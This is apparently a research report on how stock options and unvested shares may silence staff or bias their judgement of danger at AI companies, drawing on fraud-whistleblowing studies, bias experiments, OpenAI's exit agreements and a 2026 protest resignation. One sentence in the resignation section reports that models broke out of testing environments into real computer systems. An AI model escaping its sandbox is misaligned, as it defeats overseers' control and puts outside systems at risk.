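Financial misreporting usually makes a company look more successful than it is and so raises its share price. Staff with options gain while the deception lasts and lose when someone exposes it. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies grant more options while they are misreporting and whether those grants go with fewer whistleblowers. They studied 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011. Posner (2016) gives the averages:

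| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all company shares |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during the violation | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after its discovery | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| During the violation, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| During the violation, where no employee did | 2.44% |

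The last two averages are both below the 2.49 per cent for misreporting companies as a whole, so they must come from a somewhat different set of cases. The gap between them is large, and it also appears in the options employees had accumulated, which covered 6.14 per cent of the shares at companies without a whistleblower and 3.47 per cent at companies with one.

Call and colleagues suggest that managers may use options to discourage whistleblowing, but they admit that their evidence is circumstantial because they couldn't observe why anyone spoke or stayed silent. Sloan, in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, finds the evidence puzzling in several respects and thinks further research must rule out other explanations. One possibility is that fast-growing companies both grant more options and face more pressure to exaggerate their results. Another is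 that whistleblowing is more common in industries such as healthcare, where the law often rewards it, and that those industries may use fewer options. The sample also omits any deception that never led to a lawsuit, so it misses cases where employees' silence kept the deception hidden.

Even if the link is causal, managers' motives are unclear. They might grant options to buy silence, or they might grant them for ordinary reasons and get silence as a side effect. The side effect alone would be enough to make an AI company's pay a problem.

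Another argument is that shares should encourage people to speak up, because a fraud stopped early does less damage to the company's long-term value. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* contrasts this argument with the findings of Call and colleagues. The argument is stronger for an employee who must hold her shares for years than for one who can sell next month. At Anthropic, vesting and the lock-up force staff to hold some shares for a while, so the same terms that make leaving expensive could also give them a reason to want problems fixed.

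More recent work suggests that staff with options may also act to improve results. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that increases in ordinary employees' option pay went with more earnings management, meaning efforts to make profits look better in the short term. The increase came from changes to real business activity, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, rather than from altered accounting estimates. The link was weaker where outsiders watched the company more closely. The finding is still a correlation, but this behaviour is closer than fraud to the worry about AI companies, because shortening a test period to launch before a quarter ends is usually legal and each person involved can defend it as a business judgement.

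### What happens to employees who expose fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had set off each scandal, and it was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. They credited a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with setting off the Enron scandal, rather than the executive Sherron Watkins. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American markets regulator (7 per cent). Employees did well because they came across the evidence at work.

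In 45 per cent of the cases, the employee who blew the whistle stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82 per cent said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, had made any difference.

Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap remained after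 adjusting for some of the other differences between healthcare and other industries, but this was not an experiment, so remaining differences could still explain some of the gap.

Those sums come from some of the largest frauds in the country. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, tracked as many as 1,168 people who brought cases under the same law and put their expected reward at about $140,000. More than a third of the employees reported losing their jobs, and only 21 per cent reported no retaliation. Their later incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower than those of similar colleagues, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The paper estimated these incomes crudely, from the neighbourhoods where people lived. Ordinary staff bore most of the loss, and middle and senior managers did not appear to lose much.

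These losses are small compared with what employees at Anthropic have at stake. Losing $6,500 a year for forty years comes to $260,000, less than 2 per cent of the $16 million in unvested RSUs that the average employee held at the offer price. AI researchers may find another well-paid job more easily than most whistleblowers, but a new salary would take a long time to replace $16 million. The retaliation rates may overstate the risk of everyday disagreement, because a False Claims Act case accuses the employer of cheating the government, while telling a manager that a test is too weak is part of a safety researcher's job.

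### From provable fraud to disputed danger

An accountant who sees false sales figures generally knows that they are false, and a court can later confirm it. Two AI researchers can read the same test results and honestly disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. If the company releases it and nothing goes wrong, the more worried researcher may still have been right, because a 1 per cent chance of disaster means no disaster 99 times out of 100. No one could therefore collect 784 cases of ignored AI danger and count the whistleblowers in each.

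The same uncertainty probably makes it easier to stay silent. Unlike an accountant who knows of a fraud, a researcher who says nothing can tell herself that the evidence is thin and that her colleagues are more experienced, and she may be right. A financial stake may therefore discourage reports of disputed danger more than reports of fraud, although no study has measured this.

The research on misreporting applies most directly when an AI company makes a false statement that someone can check. A company might claim to have run a test it skipped, or tell investors it follows a safety policy it has dropped. An employee who knows this is in much the same position as the accountant, and she can be proved right without any theory of catastrophic risk. If the false statement breaks securities law, she may also qualify for the SEC's reward scheme, which Posner describes as paying 10 to 30 per cent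 of the penalties. The scheme began in August 2011, too late to affect most of the cases that Call and colleagues studied. Even at 30 per cent, the penalties would have to exceed $53 million for the reward to match $16 million in unvested RSUs.

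## Whether a stake changes what people believe about danger

Suppose a researcher sees a worrying test result and still tells her manager that the model is safe to release. She may be lying to protect her shares, or she may have made a mistake she would also have made on a flat salary. She may have joined the company because she already thought people exaggerate the dangers of AI, which would be a selection effect. Or her belief may be self-serving, meaning that she sincerely thinks the model is safe but would have read the same result differently if she owned no shares.

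A manager can't tell just by listening to an employee whether she is lying, making an ordinary mistake, or making a self-serving one. Experimenters can separate these, at least in groups. They can reward accurate answers, which gives people a reason not to lie, and assign interests at random, so that nobody picks the side they already agree with. Ordinary mistakes should then fall in both directions, while self-serving ones should tend to favor each person's assigned interest.

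### One case file read from two sides

In the best-known experiments of this kind, two students receive the same 27 pages of background and testimony from a case in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student plays the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guesses what a judge awarded after reading the same material, and earns a reward for guessing close to the actual award, $30,560. They then have 30 minutes to settle, and both pay legal fees for every five minutes they take.

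Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) describe in *Creating Convergence* an experiment in which plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice defendants' guesses, although both had read the same pages. In a 1995 version, which Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, some students learned their role before reading the file and others only after making their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. The original researchers had expected this because they thought it easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to revise a fair estimate after making it. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and got largely the same results.

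Babcock and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They split 98 business students into 49 pairs and asked both students in 23 of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case. In the other 26 pairs, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783, and 35 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. Among the pairs who had listed weaknesses, the gap was $4,676, small enough to be due to chance, and only 4 per cent failed to settle. Telling people about the bias had made no difference in earlier work. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. An AI researcher's assurance that she knows about the bias and corrects for it is therefore weak evidence that she has corrected for it.

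Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias either. Stark and Milyavsky ran a similar exercise with 468 law students and note that earlier research found the bias in practising lawyers too. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports it among Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, although real negotiators may also slant their answers for tactical reasons.

These experiments used small sums or course credit, and nobody knows whether the bias grows when the stake is $16 million in unvested RSUs. A plaintiff also has a side to be loyal to, not just money to gain. In a 1954 study that Babcock and colleagues cite, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same football game, and each group saw more fouls by the other team, though nobody paid them to. If belonging to a side is enough to bias people, AI staff would be biased toward their employer even if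 they were paid only in cash.

Uri Gneezy and co-authors came closer to isolating the effect of money in *Bribing the Self*. In their experiments, advisers recommended one of two options to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Advisers who learned about the commission before examining the options favoured that option more than advisers who learned about it after forming a view, although both groups knew about the commission before giving their advice.

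### What mortgage traders did with their own houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, a business known as securitisation. After house prices collapsed, many people assumed that insiders in this business had seen the crash coming and kept selling anyway. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at the insiders' own homes.

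"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace the property deals of 400 midlevel managers in mortgage securitization, taken from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. It did the same for 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise real estate law. An insider who expected a housing crash should have sold any spare homes, or at least not bought more.

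In 2005 the securitisation managers made about 12 purchases of second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for who already owned several homes, the gap with the analysts is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap with the lawyers could be. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, but that comparison rests on only 52 people. The managers also did not sell noticeably faster than the other groups before prices began to fall. Over the decade their housing trades did worse than the analysts', and managers who sold mortgage securities did worse than managers who bought them.

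This is good evidence that most of these people weren't privately expecting a crash, but weaker evidence that their pay caused their optimism. Cheng and colleagues say that their tests can't distinguish between reasons for missing the bubble, and that even someone who weighed all the information rationally might have missed it. The sellers' poor results are consistent with self-serving belief, since their income depended on the product looking sound, but optimists may also have been more likely to become sellers.

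The study also doesn't show what the managers thought of the particular loans they packaged. They weren't subprime borrowers themselves, and emails disclosed in later lawsuits show some people in the business calling the securities garbage. A trader could think a security was rubbish and still believe house prices would keep rising. Similarly, an AI engineer could know exactly what is wrong with her company's latest model and still be too confident that things will turn out well.

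The same test is hard to run on AI staff, because an engineer who fears a global catastrophe can't protect her money from it the way a trader who feared a housing crash could by selling his house. Cash would be as worthless as shares if everyone died, so keeping shares doesn't show that someone thinks extinction is unlikely. Anthropic's staff kept much of their equity in the early 2026 sale, but that is better evidence of what they expected of the share price than of how much danger they saw. Cheng and colleagues avoided a related problem by not using trades in company stock, which loyalty affects.

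### "Better us than them"

The belief most open to suspicion at AI companies is that someone will build very powerful AI anyway, so it is better for a careful company to do it first. Anthropic's version is a "race to the top", in which a company shows it can be careful and still succeed commercially, and rivals then compete on safety. A spokesperson repeated this argument to Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

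The belief that a careful company must stay in front is convenient for shareholders and unusually hard to dislodge. Bad test results count against the belief that AI is safe, but they can strengthen this one, because the more dangerous the technology is, the more it matters who builds it. Staff can therefore be completely frank about the danger and still have a self-serving belief about what to do.

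The belief that a company does good by joining the AI race assumes that rivals would build the technology anyway, that the company is more careful than they are, and that its joining doesn't speed them up enough to cancel the benefit. People state the last assumption less often. A shareholder has the most to lose from examining it, because if it is false, her company's success may be making the problem worse.

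Many staff worried about AI before they held shares, so the shares can't have caused that worry in the first place. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders did so largely because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, although some also mentioned personal conflicts. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community.

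This reply has some merit, and the experiments on timing support it. An early employee who thought the question through before joining resembles a student who reads the case file before learning her role, so her first estimate should be fairly free of the bias. But since 2021 she has had to judge new evidence about how rivals responded to Anthropic, whether its models sped up the race and how well its safety methods work, all while knowing which side she was on. Her shares could therefore stop her from giving up her original belief, even if they did not create it.

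Someone can also worry about AI without thinking that Anthropic should build it. People who shared the founders' worry have since split over the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Those who accepted the case for building were more likely to join and stay, so selection alone would make the staff favor building. Hiring people for their commitment to the mission may strengthen this effect.

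Researchers could look for bias by asking staff at every leading AI company which company is the most careful. If most people at each company named their own, most of them would have to be wrong. But even without shares, people might choose an employer because they think it is the most careful, or favor it out of loyalty. Researchers would therefore also need to ask how much stock each person holds.

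### Comparing company staff with outsiders

Surveys of AI experts include few people from frontier AI companies, meaning those developing the most capable models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts and lists the type of employer for 227 of them. Only nine of those 227 worked at a frontier AI company, which is too few to support a comparison with the rest.

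Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) compared the groups more directly in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 people about AI that could automate AI research. The interviewees included seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those who expressed little concern were mostly academics, although company staff should have been the least worried if shares simply made people play down danger. Company researchers generally saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, and all of them said their colleagues regularly discussed it.

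This counts against the crude version of the worry but settles little else. People who expect powerful AI tend to expect profits as well as danger, and some interviewees pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors. Company staff also see unreleased models, which could make them better informed. Other interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject, and the study didn't compare people by how much stock they held.

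Groups can also disagree widely for reasons unrelated to shares. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 40 to 60 per cent. AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent to a very similar question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests several reasons for the gap, including who chose to attend, small differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that changes in wording can shift experts' answers substantially, and that experts have no track record of forecasting on this subject.

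A large survey showing that company staff were less worried than independent researchers wouldn't prove that owning shares had changed the staff's minds. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out an effect either, because a company could recruit unusually worried people and then make them slightly less worried, leaving them about as worried as the independent researchers. Surveying the same people before and after their holdings changed sharply in value would be more informative. The survey should ask not only how dangerous they think AI is but also what evidence would justify a delay at their own company, because that is where financial interest and concern about danger conflict.

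### Why a motive doesn't refute a belief

Even clear proof of bias wouldn't show that a belief was false. A plaintiff who guessed $30,000 in the motorcycle case had a motive to guess high and was almost exactly right. Nearly everyone with an opinion about AI has some motive for holding it, including critics. Academics told Field and colleagues that taking rapid self-improvement seriously could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", which gives academics a professional reason to doubt it.

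A motive changes how far an outsider should rely on someone's word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of being safe before anyone reviews it. An independent reviewer calls safe models safe 90 per cent of the time and wrongly calls dangerous ones safe 20 per cent of the time. A reviewer with a large stake leans toward approval, so she calls safe models safe 98 per cent of the time and dangerous ones safe 60 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the independent reviewer's approval raises the chance that the model is safe to about 82 per cent, while approval from the reviewer with a stake raises it to only about 62 per cent.

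| Who speaks | Chance the model is safe if they call it safe | Chance it is dangerous if they call it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | 82% | 89% |
| Reviewer with a large stake | 62% | 95% |

The shareholder's approval counts for something, but much less than the independent reviewer's. The shareholder's warning counts for more, because she rarely gives one without good reason. The same reasoning applies to funders and officials who own AI shares. Nobody knows how large the bias is, so an outsider can't work out how much to discount a real employee's judgment. But if the company publishes its test results, other people can check them and depend much less on anyone's word. The discount matters most when the evidence stays inside the company and only people with shares have seen it.

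## Unvested shares as the price of resigning in protest

An employee can make outsiders discount her opinion less by giving up her shares before she speaks. They have some reason to believe a person who resigns in protest, because she has lost money by acting on her opinion. At a fast-growing AI company, most of the cost is the unvested shares she leaves behind.

### What a leaver gives up

The amount an employee gives up by resigning can grow quickly when the company's valuation rises. Suppose an engineer joins a company valued at $350 billion and receives a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years. A year later, investors value the company at $1.4 trillion. If the company has issued no new shares, her grant is now worth $8 million. A quarter of it has vested, so if she leaves she keeps $2 million and gives up $6 million.

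If the valuation had stayed at $350 billion, she would have given up $1.5 million. Resigning now costs her four times as much, although her contract is the same. Dilution would lower that figure a little: if the company had issued a fifth more shares during the year, the share price would have risen about 3.3-fold and she would give up $5 million.

The sum also depends on when she leaves and what else the company has promised her:

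| When she leaves | Keeps | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Month 12, valuation still $350 billion | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Month 12, valuation $1.4 trillion | $2 million | $6 million |
| The same, with a $1 million retention grant due in month 24 | $2 million | $7 million |
| Month 11, valuation $1.4 trillion, one-year cliff | nothing | $8 million |
| Month 11, valuation $1.4 trillion, monthly vesting and no cliff | $1.8 million | $6.2 million |
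| Month 36, valuation $1.4 trillion | $6 million | $2 million |

A retention grant is extra shares or cash for people who stay until a given date. It makes leaving more expensive only until that date, so a worried employee has a reason to put off resigning until she receives it.

A cliff has a modest effect on the total but a large effect on timing. With a one-year cliff, the engineer gains $2 million by working through month twelve, compared with about $167,000 without one. An employee who sees something alarming in month eleven therefore has an unusually strong reason to say nothing for a few weeks, particularly since being dismissed would cost her as much as resigning.

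OpenAI paid retention bonuses in 2025, which made leaving more expensive for the staff who received them. It also removed its vesting cliff, so new staff lose less if they leave early. This does not help staff who have already passed the cliff. A new hire who resigns keeps only the shares she earned in the months she worked and gives up the rest of her grant.

### Waiting for a listing

An upcoming stock market listing gives the engineer reasons to wait, though it doesn't change how many shares she would lose by resigning. If she expects investors to value the company at $1.75 trillion when it lists, she will value her unvested shares at $7.5 million rather than $6 million. Vested options can also hold her back. Many companies give departing employees only about three months to exercise them, and at a private company she would have to pay the exercise price, and often tax, for shares she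 can't yet sell. After the listing, she can sell some of the shares to pay for the rest.

Staff who wait don't always gain, because the share price can fall. Nolan reported on 28 November 2026 that Anthropic's market value had fallen from $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading to closer to $1 trillion. At exactly $1 trillion, the engineer in the example would give up about $4.3 million by leaving after a year. Shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, also fell sharply in the six months after it listed, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, which reduced the value of the shares staff had kept.

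The $6 million also overstates her loss in one respect, because it is pay for three years of work that she won't do. If another technology company offered her a new grant of the same original size, $2 million over four years, she would earn back $1.5 million over the next three years. The other $4.5 million is growth in the old grant, which a new employer usually has no reason to replace, though a rival AI company that badly wants her might. So an engineer who objects to one company can recover part of the loss by joining a competitor, but may recover very little if she leaves the industry because she thinks all of it is reckless.

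### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employee who leaves normally loses only her unvested shares. She keeps her vested shares whatever she later says about the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers put vested shares at risk too.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left by mid-April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. He refused to sign the exit agreement OpenAI gave him.

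The journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox that May, in a passage that the blogger Willison quotes. It barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

Exit agreements often include a promise not to disparage the employer, but companies usually offer something in return, such as extra severance pay. OpenAI offered only to let people keep what they had already earned. Its letters told departing staff to sign within 60 days to keep their vested units. Some got only seven days, although the company gave them more time when they pressed for it. Piper reported that when people objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI threatened to exclude them from future tender offers. That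 was nearly as serious, because a tender offer was the only practical way to sell the units.

Kokotajlo later wrote in an online discussion that the equity he gave up was hard to value but had probably made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wanted to keep the right to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say and was a little afraid of press attention. Confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say.

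Others in the discussion asked whether he might have done more good by signing and giving the money away. That is a fair question in general, but here his refusal helped expose the agreement itself. People who had signed could not tell anyone about it, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment.

The company retreated within days. Sam Altman posted on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing, "Vested equity is vested equity". He also said he had been unaware of the provision, Getahun reported in Business Insider. Four days later, Vox published leaked documents which, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that used equity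 as leverage over former staff. OpenAI said its executives had noticed the problem in February and begun changing the paperwork in April, but it was still using similar terms on 29 April.

OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban bound both sides. Kokotajlo kept the equity he had expected to lose. He later joined other current and former staff in an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. The company's assurance about tender offers was weaker. It said former staff could sell regardless of where they worked, but did not promise that they could sell regardless of what they said about the company.

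Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's vested equity may well be true. But a company doesn't have to carry out a threat if everyone complies, and nobody is publicly known to have refused before Kokotajlo.

### The cost of leaving and the cost of speaking

The OpenAI agreement attached a financial penalty to speech, separate from the money an employee lost by leaving. The engineer in the example gives up $6 million when she resigns. On ordinary terms, she can then speak freely, within her duty of confidentiality, without risking more money. Under OpenAI's old terms, she could also have lost the $2 million she had already earned, and that risk would have lasted for the rest of her life.

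Forfeiture on leaving can't explain why a former employee with no unvested shares stays silent, but a threat to her vested shares could. A company can remove that threat by deleting a clause, and it loses only the silence of former staff. Making unvested shares less costly to give up is harder, because companies grant them partly to keep staff.

Even without such a clause, former employees can worry about their vested shares. In July 2026, a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing" about vested equity he couldn't sell, which was a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He suspected most of his former colleagues were too busy working to dwell on theirs. OpenAI let current and former staff sell shares the following month.

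### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. That summer, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems.

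Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

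He also told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff had to stay six months before any shares vested, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, in reply to people who suspected that talk of extinction was a way to advertise the models' power.

He gave up his whole grant, but its size isn't public. If it followed the usual four-year vesting schedule, an eighth would have vested after two more months. By his account, that date fell in early November, shortly before the listing. He had joined recently, so an early colleague with the same views might have had to give up far more.

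It is difficult to find a financial motive for what Coxon wrote. He still owned shares in OpenAI and could in theory have gained from damaging Anthropic, but he attacked both companies and suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models, which would be unlikely to raise OpenAI's valuation. His OpenAI shares may have made it easier for him to afford to leave Anthropic. By his own account he was leaving the industry, so he wasn't expecting a rival to make up what he lost by leaving.

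### The replies to Coxon

Several people who still worked at the companies agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called for "extreme caution", and that two of OpenAI's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down.

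Five days after the resignation, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But paddo, a technology blogger, notes that they agreed only about the danger. Coxon had raised the idea of a ban, whereas Amodei had just written in an essay that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In paddo's view, Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, and his agreement changed nothing. The blogger wrote this before Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November, though no public evidence connects the delay to Coxon.

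*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon's own figure was four months, and paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. By any of these accounts, he left before his shares began to vest, so the dispute affects how much he could have learned about Anthropic but not how much he gave up. He had also spent most of the three years at OpenAI, so his view of the industry didn't rest on his time at Anthropic alone.

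Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do about the danger. This is a little unfair, because Coxon did mention a ban, though he didn't explain how it would work. Sceptics also noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. As paddo replies, anyone who leaves with a message may brief a newspaper first, and the planning doesn't affect whether Coxon's colleagues were right to confirm what he wrote.

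The shares Coxon gave up probably didn't cause the attention. The posts already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported the forfeiture, and paddo counted 169 million four days later. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI got about 6 million. Paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who backed Coxon up, which fits the timing better than admiration for his sacrifice does.

Those colleagues complicate the claim that the threat of forfeiting shares keeps people quiet. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and still published an estimate that most companies would hate a senior employee to publish. But Anthropic warned investors about extinction a month later, so he was disagreeing with its tone more than its position. A public call for Anthropic to stop training models would have been a harder test of the claim. The replies also don't show why the people who agreed with Coxon stayed.

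### Whether cash lets people leave

Share sales could also have the opposite effect, by giving people enough money to resign. Selling vested shares doesn't reduce the number of unvested ones an employee would lose, but it makes the loss easier to bear. Someone with $500,000 who forfeits $6 million gives up 92 per cent of what she would otherwise have had, while someone with $20 million gives up 23 per cent. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose about 85 per cent, which very few people would do.

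On the morning of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. No exodus was publicly known by early December 2026, but two weeks is far too short a test. Under the lock-up, the engineer from the beginning of the report could raise only $332,000 before tax on the first day, at the offer price, while she would lose $3.32 million by leaving. The larger sales come after the annual results in early 2027, so any effect of the cash on departures should show up from then on.

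The listing should free the earliest employees most, because they have the most vested stock to sell and many have little left to vest from their first and most valuable grants. Most of them came from the AI safety community, so they may also be the employees most worried about AI. Some might use that freedom to speak out. But if many retire or start charities instead, a larger share of Anthropic's staff would be people who joined when it was already rich, and the selection effect would make the staff more inclined to favour speed.

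A rise in departures wouldn't by itself show that money had been holding back dissent, because people with $20 million leave demanding jobs for many reasons. A rise in departures over safety would be stronger evidence, especially if people said they had wanted to leave earlier. But such departures are hard to count. When Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" but didn't say specifically why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

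OpenAI has a longer record of departures, but it is also hard to interpret. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months, as of August 2024. OpenAI had held several tender offers by then, so some of these people probably had cash from selling shares. They had also lived through the failed attempt to remove Altman, the departure of their team's leaders and the scandal over exit agreements. Their shares didn't stop them from leaving, but nobody has published what each of them gave up, or whether those who stayed had more to lose.

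### The people who stayed

Almost everything known about protest resignations comes from people who resigned, the ones the money did not stop. Suppose 100 researchers at a company think it is being reckless. Ten resign and say why, 60 stay because they believe they can help from inside, and 30 stay because they can't face losing their shares. The shares have kept three quarters of those who would otherwise have resigned, but a journalist who interviews only the ten will find that all of them were willing to give up the money, and might conclude that shares don't matter much.

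These numbers are invented. The true figure could be two rather than 30, and the resignations would look the same either way. Some of the 30 will leave later, after a vesting date or a retention payment, without giving their reasons, so outsiders will count them as ordinary departures.

Many of Coxon's thousands of colleagues may think the company is doing the right thing, and would still think so if all their shares vested tomorrow. The silence of those who stay therefore doesn't show that they secretly agree with Coxon either.

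A company could learn more by asking its staff, in an anonymous survey, whether they would leave if all their shares vested today, and why. The answers would be imperfect, since people often misjudge what they would do with money they don't yet have, and many would say yes only because they were tired. But the survey would find people who would leave over safety, whom a count of resignations misses. Comparing them with colleagues who hold similar views but have less left to vest would show whether forfeiture is keeping worried staff in their jobs.

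## The 2023 OpenAI petition and the power of staff who own shares

An employee who resigns alone gives up their unvested shares and usually changes little at the company. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave together. They had no vote over the board, but within two days it had agreed to bring back the chief executive it had dismissed, and most directors had agreed to step down.

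### Five days in November

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business at the time, and its directors chose their own successors, so neither investors nor staff could vote them out. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*), and they told the staff little more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as board chair and resigned the same day. Three senior researchers resigned that night.

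Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor, and others spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Talks broke down on Sunday night, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

In a letter released on Monday, staff said they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft unless every director stepped down and Altman and Brockman came back. They said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by that morning, more than 700 by that night, and about 740 in the end. Sutskever signed, although he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, then promised publicly that Microsoft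 would match their pay.

Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

The petition is much better evidence of staff's power over a board than of how they would respond to a delay in AI development. It is poor evidence of the latter because the staff were not rejecting a pause. An independent review later found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened.

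### The $86 billion share sale

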